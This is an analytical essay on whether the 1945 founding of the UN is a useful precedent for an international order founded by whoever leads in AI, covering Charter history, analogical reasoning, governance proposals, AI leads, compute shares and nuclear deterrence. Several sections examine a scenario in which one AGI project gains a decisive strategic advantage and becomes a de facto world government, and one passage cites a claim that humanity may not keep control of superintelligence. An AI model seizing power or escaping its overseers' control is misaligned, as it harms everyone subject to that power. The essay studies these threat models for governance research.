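# Limits of the UN founding as a precedent for an order founded by AI leaders

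## The 1945 founding and the AI order it is compared with

Fifty-one countries founded the United Nations (UN) in 1945, at the end of the Second World War, to keep the peace and to cooperate on economic and social problems. Its founding treaty, the Charter, makes all member states formally equal but gives five of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) permanent seats on the Security Council, the body responsible for peace and security. Each of the five can block most of the Council's decisions. Russia now holds the Soviet seat.

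Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in how the UN was founded. They think AI may give whichever state or company leads in it an unusual amount of power, and they ask how such a leader could set up an order that others would accept. The UN's founding is among the most prominent modern cases of a few strong states drafting rules for many weaker ones and getting them to sign. How useful it is as a precedent for AI depends on how similar the two cases are.

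### From wartime alliance to Charter

The name "United Nations" was in use before the organisation existed. On 1 January 1942 twenty-six states at war with the Axis powers signed the Declaration by United Nations, a statement of common aims, and twenty-one more joined them later. It contained no plan for a permanent body. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and China first committed themselves to one at Moscow in the autumn of 1943, according to *Preparatory Years*, the UN's own account of the period. They wanted it to be open to all "peace-loving" states, large and small.

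Leo Pasvolsky of the US State Department began work on a postwar organisation in 1939, and from early 1942 a special subcommittee met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943 the American draft had a small council in which the four powers held a veto, an assembly of all nations, a secretariat and a court. These details come from *Research note on the UN Charter*, written by van der Merwe and Hadshar for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. They spent about twenty hours on the research, and no specialist historian reviewed it. Their finding that the United States and Britain did most of the drafting is still useful, partly because they looked at a dispute over the credit. American sources describe the Charter as almost wholly American work, but Ehrhardt's 2020 study of the British Foreign Office persuaded van der Merwe and Hadshar that London let Washington take the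 credit to keep American opinion favourable.

The four powers combined their national drafts into one at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between 21 August and 7 October 1944. The Americans and British met first with the Soviet delegation and then separately with the Chinese. The resulting proposals became the working document for the later conference, but they left a large gap on voting in the Security Council. The delegates could not agree on whether a state should vote on a dispute to which it was a party, and the American Historical Association's *Building a Workable Peace* (1946) calls the problem "insoluble" at that stage.

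Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the Security Council's voting formula at Yalta, in the Crimea, in February 1945. Any seven of the Council's eleven members could decide a procedural matter, while other decisions needed seven votes that included those of all the permanent members (the text is in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference*). The British and Americans also promised to support founding membership for two Soviet republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia (now Belarus). Invitations to a general conference went out on 5 March, and the invited governments learned of the voting formula at the same time.

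Only states that had declared war on Germany and Japan and subscribed to the 1942 declaration were invited to the conference, which met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945. Of the forty-seven subscribers, Poland did not attend because it had no generally recognised government. The conference admitted Argentina, Denmark and two Soviet republics, bringing the total to fifty. Every part of the Charter had to win a two-thirds majority, according to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*, although the five principal powers also consulted one another informally throughout.

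The veto caused trouble from the beginning. Henry Atkinson, the head of an American church peace organisation and a consultant to the US delegation, wrote home about it as the conference opened. In *First-hand Report from the San Francisco Conference*, Atkinson (1945) said that the smaller nations wanted to know how much authority they would have in the Security Council and were insisting that the whole issue "must be reconsidered". A sub-committee of the conference later sent the four sponsoring governments written questions about the veto. The sponsors replied in a joint statement, endorsed by France, that the Yalta formula was "essential if an international organization is to be created". The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's voting practice, reproduces the statement in full. The Charter's final wording on voting follows the Yalta text almost word for word.

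Accounts differ on how much was still open at San Francisco. According to *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), a law journal article, the scope of the veto and how many and which states would have it were unresolved until the last few days. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of veto was nearly inevitable, since the US Congress insisted on one and the Soviet Union would have demanded the same. But they agree that the number five was largely accidental. France got its place mainly because Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence, and the French needed persuading.

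The conference adopted the Charter unanimously on 25 June 1945, and the delegates signed it the next day, three weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb. Poland signed in October. The Charter took effect and the UN came into being only on 24 October, once the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified the Charter through their own constitutional procedures.

### Equality, seats, veto and amendment

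Four of the Charter's rules matter most for the comparison with AI. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members", meaning equal legal standing. Members are most equal in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, whatever its size, but the Assembly has less power than the Security Council. The Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, whereas under Article 25 all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

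Article 23 gives five named states permanent seats and leaves the Assembly to elect the other members for two-year terms. There were six elected members in 1945 and there are ten now. The article still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, although the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet seat after the Soviet Union collapsed. Neither change involved an amendment.

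The veto comes from Article 27, which does not use the word. Non-procedural decisions need nine of fifteen votes (originally seven of eleven), "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five can defeat a decision by voting against it. By practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

The negotiators at Dumbarton Oaks could not agree on whether a permanent member could veto action in a dispute to which it was a party. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council is voting on sanctions or military force. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement against itself. The sponsors also declared in their joint statement that if members disagreed about whether a matter was procedural, and so exempt from the veto, that preliminary question would be subject to the veto.

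The sponsors defended this arrangement as an improvement on the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, where every Council member could block a substantive decision. The new formula reduced the number of vetoes. The five permanent members also could not act alone, because they needed at least two elected members to reach seven votes, and five elected members voting together could stop them. Today the five need four elected members, and seven of the ten can block. The sponsors' main argument was that the great powers would carry most of the burden of keeping the peace, and nobody could expect them to act on decisions they had opposed. This is a reason for letting a great power stay out of an operation, but a weaker reason for letting it forbid an operation by others, which the veto also allows.

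Article 108 makes the Charter's other rules hard to change. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members. Changes proposed by a review conference under Article 109 would need the same ratification. By the United Nations' count, member states have amended the Charter three times, with the last change taking effect in 1973. They enlarged the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council and adjusted some voting thresholds to match. The Assembly approved the Security Council's enlargement in 1963 by 96 votes to 11. The five permanent seats and the veto have not changed, and no majority can remove them without the consent of the states that hold them.

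### What a founding by AI leaders would mean

No order of this kind exists for AI, only proposals and forecasts, most of which depend on a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Usage varies, especially for AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

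Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what could happen if one project builds AGI before anyone else and can make the system do what its designers intend. Somebody must decide whose instructions the system follows, and the obvious candidate is the project's own governing board. If AGI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows quickly, a process often called an intelligence explosion, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army in a short time, and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. Unless others restrained it early, the project would hold a decisive strategic advantage and would in effect be a world government, whether or not anyone had planned one.

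Each step could fail. Bottlenecks might slow AI progress, or competitors might catch up within months, leaving the leader strong but not dominant. Forethought describes the scenario as speculative and the note as work in progress. How far the scenario applies depends on how fast the improvement runs, how long it lasts and how much of it the project can manage without outside suppliers, all of which are still unknown. An AI leader (the state, company or group with the most capable systems) could also found an order from a much weaker position, by bargaining as the great powers did.

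The founder might be **one state alone**. The usual example is a project run by the US government. No partner would have a formal right to refuse, so other countries would have to apply pressure from outside. Forethought suggests that they might gain access to the model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained AI system, by threatening war or threatening to withhold components needed for chipmaking.

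Forethought has the most detailed plan for how a small group of states could found an order by treaty. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the international body that ran the first global system of communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later, without founder status. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Non-members that agreed to the same restraint would receive a share of the equity, cheap access to the systems, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

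The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most matters by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights or changing the principles that the AI follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have an effective veto over those decisions, because the other founders could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it. No other founder would have a veto, but any four of them could block a major decision together. Their position would be similar to that of the elected members of the Security Council, with one superpower in place of the five permanent members. Unlike the Charter, the plan has an expiry date. Permanent arrangements would replace it within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

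The remaining possibility is that one or more companies reach AGI under ordinary commercial law and find themselves making decisions that states normally make. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a model in which a publicly traded corporation would develop AGI and private investors and national wealth funds around the world would buy its shares, spreading ownership, and some influence, beyond the home country. One reader objected that this would legitimise an enormous gain in wealth and influence for the founders and early investors of AI companies, a small group who in his view had already made the world less safe. The objection has force against any order that gives founders privileges for having been early.

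These versions are not equally likely, though the judgements here come from a single research organisation, Forethought. It considers a private company the least likely to become a de facto world government, because the company's home state starts with far more physical force, can monitor the company, and can take control of it. A company could still build AGI first and hand its government the role of founder, perhaps in a hurry. Forethought tentatively calls the treaty feasible. It expects a treaty to become much more likely if American leaders come to believe that an intelligence explosion is near, but thinks they probably won't believe this. Without a treaty, it considers American dominance the most likely outcome, with either a company or a public-private partnership developing the AI.

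The Charter and these imagined foundings differ in six ways that could weaken the comparison. Several great powers negotiated in 1945, while an AI founding might have one leader. The permanent members justified their privileges by their role as the chief powers in a shared war, but AI leaders would owe theirs to technology. Smaller states could refuse to sign the Charter, but it is unclear what they could withhold from an AI leader. The states that joined the UN consented to it, whereas a holder of a decisive strategic advantage might not need anyone's consent. Governments founded the UN, but companies might be among the founders of an AI order. Finally, the founders may have different expectations about their future power, and one that expects to decline has a reason to share control that one expecting to stay ahead does not.

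## How a precedent supports a conclusion

Whether any of these six differences matters depends on the conclusion drawn from the comparison. *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, reports that the historian David Hackett Fischer called a "perfect analogy" a contradiction in terms. Since every analogy involves differences, a list of differences between 1945 and AI does not by itself refute that conclusion.

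### Forecast, design and justification

An argument about AI can use the founding of the UN in three ways. One is to forecast what leading powers will do when they set up an order for others. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was likely to join without a veto in 1945, so one might expect any state that leads in AI to stay out of a body that could overrule it.

The founding can also serve as a design, a source of rules to copy or avoid. The Charter's drafters used the League of Nations this way. Charles Webster, a history professor who helped lead the British planning, wrote case studies of earlier agreements among great powers. His colleague Gladwyn Jebb thought the League's system close to perfect on paper. "The only trouble about it was that it wouldn't work," Jebb said in a passage that van der Merwe and Hadshar quote. He blamed the great powers' failure to agree on essentials.

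The UN's founding in 1945 can be used to justify a new order. The argument is that a few strong states gave themselves privileges then and the result was acceptable, so a similar founding by AI leaders would be acceptable now. This use needs a moral premise, unlike using the precedent for a forecast or a design.

A single difference can undermine one of these uses without undermining the others. AI leaders have not fought a war together, which weakens the case that they would deserve seats like those of the permanent members. It weakens the forecast much less. Republicans in the Senate objected a generation before the UN's founding that the League impinged on American sovereignty, and a Senate considering an AI treaty could have the same worry without any war. The design also still applies, because a rule that lets elected members block the permanent ones works the same way however the permanent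 members got their seats.

### Which differences count

An argument from analogy starts from two cases, a source and a target, that are alike in known respects. It concludes that the target plausibly shares some further feature of the source. Here the source is the founding of the UN in 1945, and the target is the founding of an order by AI leaders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this basic form and reports that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good arguments of this form from bad ones.

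Counting similarities does not show whether a precedent supports a conclusion, because a real similarity can be irrelevant to that conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

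The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave a more useful account in 1966. She distinguished horizontal relations, which are the similarities and differences between two cases, from vertical relations, which hold between features within one case. A few strong states took the lead in 1945 and a few may do so with AI, which is a horizontal similarity. The connection between the great powers' veto and their willingness to join the UN is a vertical relation. Hesse held that an acceptable argument needs some observable similarities between the cases, a causal connection within the source (here, the UN founding), and no essential feature of the source that is known to be missing from the target (the AI order). Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. In Hesse's view, this analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the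 theory of fluid flow.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which differences count as essential should depend on the argument. A rectangle and a box differ in many ways that look essential, but a mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter can still reasonably guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Paul Bartha's 2010 model applies this idea by requiring a clear connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature in question, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. Jebb's complaint about the League follows the same reasoning. The League's rules depended on agreement among the great powers, and good rules did not help where that agreement was missing.

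Some differences strengthen an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The comparison gives better support for life on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than on Mars today, even though today's frozen Mars is more like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder.

The closest model for using 1945 as a justification is the way courts decide how far a ruling extends. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in it. One reason was that the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, because the reason for the first decision also covered the lift. Another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a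 defective crane, since he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. If the founding of 1945 was acceptable for some reason, it is a precedent for an order founded by AI leaders only where that reason also applies.

### What policymakers do with analogies

Political leaders rarely distinguish the three uses. *Beware of Munich* (Khong 2021) describes how President Lyndon Johnson, while deciding whether to intervene massively in Vietnam, wrote himself a note: "To give in = another Munich." At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but failed to persuade him.

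Khong's book *Analogies at War* traces American choices in Vietnam to three comparisons: Munich, the Korean War, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. His main claim, according to the summary at the bookseller Angus & Robertson, is that leaders use analogies to think as well as to sell policies they have already chosen. According to The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, Khong uses the term "analogical explanation" for leaders' use of analogies to make sense of a new situation, evaluate it, and forecast an action's results. If he is right, an analogy that justifies a policy can also distort the forecast behind it.

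In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard proposed that officials list what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming, and then write down the likenesses and differences between the present and any past case that came up (Donato 2024, *A Framework for Foresight*). May thought a discussion should go on until it had produced at least three of each. This guards against haste, but listing more differences doesn't help if they are irrelevant.

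Their success story was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade as uninstructive. But a moral comparison between a sudden American air strike on Cuba and Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 helped persuade Kennedy against the strike. The two situations differed in almost every strategic respect, but none of those differences affected the moral point about surprise attack.

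### Who uses 1945 in arguments about AI

Van der Merwe and Hadshar use the founding mostly to forecast. They ask how important international agreements have come about in the past, and leave readers to apply the answers to AI. One answer concerns American politics. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League, so Roosevelt brought Republicans into the planning early, and the State Department sent a pamphlet with the text of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. Campaigning groups also had some influence at San Francisco. They got the word "education" into the Charter, along with a commitment to human rights and a formal link between such groups and the UN's Economic and Social Council, but the conference ignored them on security and the veto. If an AI agreement followed the same pattern, Congress and public opinion would shape it a good deal, and outside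 groups would win additions on secondary matters. The study is short and unreviewed, so it gives little support for predicting more than that.

Forethought made limited use of the note. Its collection *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes the note, treats the Charter as background research and uses Intelsat as the main model.

A proposal by Forethought in the same collection refers directly to 1945. It suggests that the United States commit in advance to a one-month pause in frontier AI development, starting when a panel of experts judges that an intelligence explosion is beginning. During that month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on matters such as AI safety, new weapons, resources in space, and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates and give their views if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal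 model weights, though the United States would probably still make the decisions. Forethought compares this offer to UN membership, which was partly a reward for joining the war against the Axis. It thinks the UN came close to providing real global governance but did not achieve it, and is still a useful reference point.

One obvious weakness of Forethought's convention is that it would have only one month and a much longer agenda than the San Francisco conference of 1945. That conference took two months to finish a text whose main outline the great powers had already settled, after years of work in Washington and London. Forethought answers that AI could help with the deliberation, that governments could extend the month, and that planning a convention would lead people to prepare the treaties ahead of time. The last point fits the record best, since most of the work on the Charter came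 before the conference.

Forethought also considers the objection that the League and the UN were both fairly weak, perhaps because no stronger version was politically possible. It replies that the Western powers are now close allies, are together far stronger than any rival, and distrust China less than they distrusted the Soviet Union after the UN's creation. These differences are meant to make the conclusion more likely, but Forethought offers no evidence for them, and an alliance that is strong now might not hold together once one member was about to pull far ahead. Forethought addresses this problem in another objection, that no treaty would bind the United States if it soon had all the power. It replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could require an international collaboration to carry out further AI development.

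The proposed body most like the Security Council comes from a plan that does not rely on the Charter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing any training run above a set size. Other states could join the council's discussions by invitation, and the council could expand.

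For this article, Scher and colleagues cite arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START treaties, under which each side checks the other. They also cite the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections. They mention the permanent members of the Security Council only as examples of states that will join if it suits their interests. They argue for the two-state council on the practical grounds that no agreement can work without the two main AI powers and that a small council can change the rules quickly. In their view, a precedent shows that governments can put a similar mechanism into practice, but does not show that the mechanism will succeed.

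These writers defend a privileged position for the leading states mainly on the grounds that those states would not otherwise take part. None of them argues that an unequal AI founding would be acceptable because the unequal founding of 1945 was. It would be easy to move from the practical claim to this moral one, but doing so requires a separate argument.

### The justifying argument

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

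1. The founding of 1945 was unequal.
2. It was acceptable all the same.
3. What made it acceptable is also present in a founding by AI leaders.
4. So a founding by AI leaders is acceptable, even though it is unequal.

The UN's founding was unequal, but the five permanent members still needed some elected members' votes to act. The precedent therefore supports at most about that much inequality, not a single founder who rules alone. Even the two-state council in the draft treaty would be more unequal than the UN of 1945, because its members could take every decision without anyone else's agreement.

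The second premise, that the founding was acceptable, does not follow from governments' unanimous adoption of the Charter, because a state may sign a poor bargain when refusing would be worse. Some people would instead judge the founding by its results, which were mixed. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe the UN as pretty ineffectual throughout the Cold War, after the United States and the Soviet Union began using the veto on matters other than war and peace. Anyone who thinks the founding was unacceptable can reject the justification for that reason and still use 1945 to predict how strong states will behave.

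The six differences count against the third premise, and how much each one matters depends on what made the founding acceptable. The sponsors of the veto appealed to necessity and to the burden that the great powers would carry. A defender of the Charter might add that the other states consented, or that five powers could restrain one another. If necessity was the reason, it hardly matters whether AI leaders have earned their position, and what matters is whether they would really refuse to take part on equal terms. If consent was the reason, the number of AI leaders matters mainly because it affects how free other states are to say no. If several reasons worked together, a difference that removes one of them weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

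Even if the third premise is false, an AI-led founding might be acceptable on other grounds. Scher and colleagues, for instance, make a case that does not depend on the precedent of 1945. They argue from the danger of extinction, which they think would justify a halt even at a probability of 10 per cent.

### A test for each difference

Each of the six differences combines a claim about 1945 with a claim about AI. A difference affects a conclusion drawn from the precedent only if both claims are true and the difference is relevant to that conclusion.

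The question about AI will often have no firm answer, so it helps to sort the facts, as Neustadt and May do, into known, unclear and presumed. The United States and China are known to be the main centres of frontier AI development. It is unclear whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it, though some writers presume that it could.

A similarity, like a difference, matters only if the conclusion depends on it. Forethought's convention proposal compares the dominance it expects the United States to have at the convention with the drafting of the Charter, which it describes as almost wholly American work. That description is doubtful, since van der Merwe and Hadshar, also writing for Forethought, describe a large British share in the drafting. The expected American dominance of the convention is a guess. An error about 1945 would hardly affect a forecast that many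 states will sign a text they had little part in writing, because the other states were in much the same position whether one country or two drafted the Charter. It would matter a great deal to anyone who cites the Charter as proof that one state can write such a text alone.

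## Five great powers and a possible single AI leader

Five states received permanent seats in 1945. A defender of their privileges could argue that having five such states made the privileges safer for everyone else, because the other four could stop any one of them from running the organisation alone. A state or company with a wide lead in AI might have no rival able to stop it. This contrast holds only if the founders of 1945 were strong enough to restrain one another and AI is likely to produce a single leader, and both conditions are open to doubt.

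### How founders can check one another

Founders check one another when each can block what the others want to do, or can make domination not worth attempting. The veto lets a state block the others. An army able to fight back, or money that a rival needs, makes domination less worthwhile. A founder can have one of these powers without the other, as France did in 1945, when it had a veto but could not have resisted the United States or the Soviet Union by itself.

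Mutual checking might protect states outside the group in two ways. If the founders need one another's agreement, any one of them can block joint action against an outsider. Rival founders also want outsiders' support, which gives them a reason to treat outsiders well.

The great powers' need to agree with one another helped smaller states at San Francisco. The Soviet delegation wanted the veto to cover the decision to discuss a dispute. The Americans refused, and Harry Hopkins, President Truman's envoy, raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow. Stalin gave way on 6 June 1945, so no permanent member can stop the Security Council from hearing a complaint. Small states wanted this too, but they got it because the United States would not accept the Soviet demand.

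Rivalry between the great powers later helped colonised peoples. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the General Assembly that colonial rule should end, and African and Asian states then won adoption of their own declaration on colonial independence by 89 votes to none. The United States, Britain and France disliked the text but abstained, because voting against it would probably have pushed new states towards Moscow.

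The veto mainly protects the permanent members, however, and two crises in the autumn of 1956 show how little it does for anyone else. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, while Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. Britain and France vetoed Council action over Egypt, and the Soviet Union vetoed it over Hungary. The British and French left Egypt within two months, largely because the United States refused to support the falling pound. Soviet troops stayed in Hungary because no Western government would risk a war to remove them. Egypt was lucky that the United States opposed the attack and could easily put pressure on the attackers.

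Founders can also check each other and still divide up other countries. In October 1944 Churchill proposed to Stalin what percentage of influence each side should have in Romania, Greece, Yugoslavia, Hungary and Bulgaria, none of which took part in the conversation. The two leaders had something to trade because each could have made trouble for the other.

### One giant, one rival and three dependants in 1945

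The Charter gave equal vetoes to five permanent members of very unequal strength. Mark Harrison's estimates in *The Economics of World War II* (1998) put American output in 1945 at more than four times that of either the Soviet Union or Britain, and nearly twice that of the Soviet Union, Britain and France combined.

World totals for 1945 are unreliable, so the table below uses Angus Maddison's estimates of world output for 1950 and Paul Bairoch's estimates of world manufacturing for 1953. Other countries had partly recovered by then, so these estimates probably understate the American lead at the end of the war. The figures for armed forces and for Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid, are rounded.

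| State | Share of world output, 1950 | Share of world manufacturing, 1953 | Forces under arms, 1945 | Lend-Lease aid received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27% | 45% | 12 million | none (gave about $50 billion) |
| Soviet Union | 10% | 11% | 11 million | $11 billion |
| Britain | 7% | 8% | 5 million | $31 billion, with its empire |
| France | 4% | 3% | 1.3 million | $3 billion |
| China | 5% | 2% | about 4 million | under $2 billion |

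In 1945 the United States produced roughly half the world's manufacturing output. Its share of total output was smaller, though writers often claim that it was half.

Britain had a large army and a worldwide empire, but it could not pay its way. Truman ended Lend-Lease soon after Japan surrendered in August 1945. In December Britain accepted an American loan of $3.75 billion, and in return promised to let holders of sterling change it freely into dollars soon afterwards. France was rebuilding its army with American equipment. China's government had lost much of its richest territory to Japan and faced a Communist rival at home. None of the three could easily have defied the United States on something it cared about, though all three still had influence. Britain, for example, shared in the drafting and succeeded in getting France a seat.

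The Soviet Union could stop the United States in one region, eastern Europe. It had suffered around 27 million deaths, and its economy was less than a quarter the size of America's, but its army occupied most of the region and nobody could remove it without unacceptable losses. It had no comparable way to threaten American territory. The United States cut its forces from 12 million to about 1.5 million within two years, but it also had the atomic bomb, which makes the balance of 1945 look even more lopsided.

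The Soviet Union cast nearly all the vetoes in the Security Council's first ten years, while the United States cast none until 1970. The Americans rarely needed a veto, because most other members voted with them.

So five powers could formally act as checks, but only two could in practice, and one of those was much stronger than the other. A comparison of 1945 with AI should therefore start from two unequal powers with a few dependent allies, which makes the two cases more alike than the phrase "five great powers" suggests. A large American lead in AI would not by itself be a break with 1945, because the United States had a large lead then as well. The difference would depend on whether anyone could still resist the United States.

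### The argument that one project could rule

Forethought gives the fullest argument that nobody could, in its scenario of an AGI project that becomes a de facto world government. The scenario has four steps:

1. One project builds AGI first and controls it.
2. The project's board has the final say over that system and every later one.
3. The project soon has superintelligence, while others do not.
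4. It turns this lead into power before anyone restrains it.

The project might then hand power back, for example by releasing its models, but that would be its own choice.

How far steps 3 and 4 go depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion, where concentration means how little the project needs outsiders. If the explosion is fast but depends on foreign chipmakers, those chipmakers have a say. If it needs no outsiders but ends after a few months, the leader gains little more than a better product.

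Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but says only that present evidence cannot rule out one that is very fast, very long and very concentrated. The argument also depends on a sequence of steps. If steps 1, 3 and 4 each had an even chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence would have about a one-in-eight chance of occurring. These odds are only illustrative, but they show how someone could find every step plausible and still think the outcome unlikely. Even so, a one-in-eight chance would be high for an event of this size.

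There is reason to doubt step 1. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster. If he is right, the first project to build one would not rule the world, because it would not control its own system. Checks between states would then matter mainly if they had slowed the race beforehand.

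Step 4 leaves room for other states to demand the model weights by threatening war or a cut in chipmaking supplies. The threats would have to come early, while the leader was still vulnerable. Forethought thinks they are less likely to work against a group of allied governments than against one country. Such a group would have more armed force, might contain the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer states outside with a reason to oppose it.

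Forethought nevertheless prefers a project run by several governments, because if one member turned authoritarian the others could resist it. Such a project would have more internal checks but face fewer from outside. That trade-off is good for its members and resembles the one Britain and France made in 1945. Everyone else would have less protection than in 1945, when the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, also had a veto.

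### How long the leads last

Step 3 looks less likely if leads in AI are short, and among companies they have been very short. In February 2025 Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took first place on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it the next month. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the score gap between the best and tenth-best models on the site had shrunk from about 12 per cent to about 5 per cent in a year.

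The gap between countries has been longer, but still short by historical standards. The same report put the difference between the best American and the best Chinese model at about 9 per cent in January 2024 and under 2 per cent in February 2025. Those figures come from votes on a website, which reflect how pleasant answers are as well as how capable the models are, so a measure built from many technical tests is a better guide. Using such a measure, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged by around three months. These estimates run only to about the end of 2025 and compare only released models, so a laboratory may be further ahead with a system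 it has not released.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast research moves. Suppose that a rival is seven months behind. If automated research made the leader's progress 50% faster, the leader would gain about ten months' worth of ordinary progress before the rival reached the same starting point. If it made progress ten times as fast, the leader would gain about seventy months' worth, and the rival could then speed up too, but from nearly six years behind. Past leads are therefore evidence against a decisive advantage only if the pace of research does not jump, which is disputed. They do show that a leader would have to act within months. Building an army or a new chip industry currently takes years, so step 4 also needs AI to shorten that time.

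Computing power is less evenly spread than model quality. In a 2025 study of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the performance was in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The study covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and Chinese owners may disclose less about their clusters. Taken at face value, the American share was larger than the country's share of world manufacturing after the Second World War.

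The US government is trying to keep it that way. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could buy under licence was the H200, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those on renting computing power in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He has an interest in saying that the policy works. President Trump was less confident that it could keep working. He wanted China to have only older chips, but told reporters that if America would not sell them, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

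OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete with one another, but all are American, so when one overtakes another, the same government can still give them orders. Competition between General Motors and Ford was likewise not seen as a restraint on the United States in 1945. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Whether or not he can enforce this, it shows that he thinks the government can direct them. Foreign customers benefit when several American suppliers compete on price and terms, but that would not protect them if Washington ordered all the suppliers to stop selling to them.

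Among states, the evidence points to a clear leader and one serious rival. That is closer to the real distribution of power in 1945 than either five great powers or a lone AI leader would be. The resemblance would end if AI research sped up sharply while the gap in computing power stayed the same.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Even a state far ahead in AI would still face other states' nuclear weapons. China has more than 600 warheads, and Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges*. To disarm a rival without bloodshed, the leading state would have to find or disable nearly all of its weapons at once, or intercept whatever survived, and be sure of success beforehand. An attack that was 99 per cent effective against 5,000 warheads would leave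 fifty. Many of Russia's warheads are in storage or awaiting dismantlement, but a handful is enough to destroy several cities.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubted that AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. A state would have to track submarines in the deep ocean and mobile launchers on land, and build missile defences that work against a large attack. Doing so depends on sensors, physics and industrial production as well as intelligence. Their argument is strong for AI that resembles today's, but weaker for a superintelligence that has compressed years of weapons research into months, because nobody can say which of these obstacles would remain.

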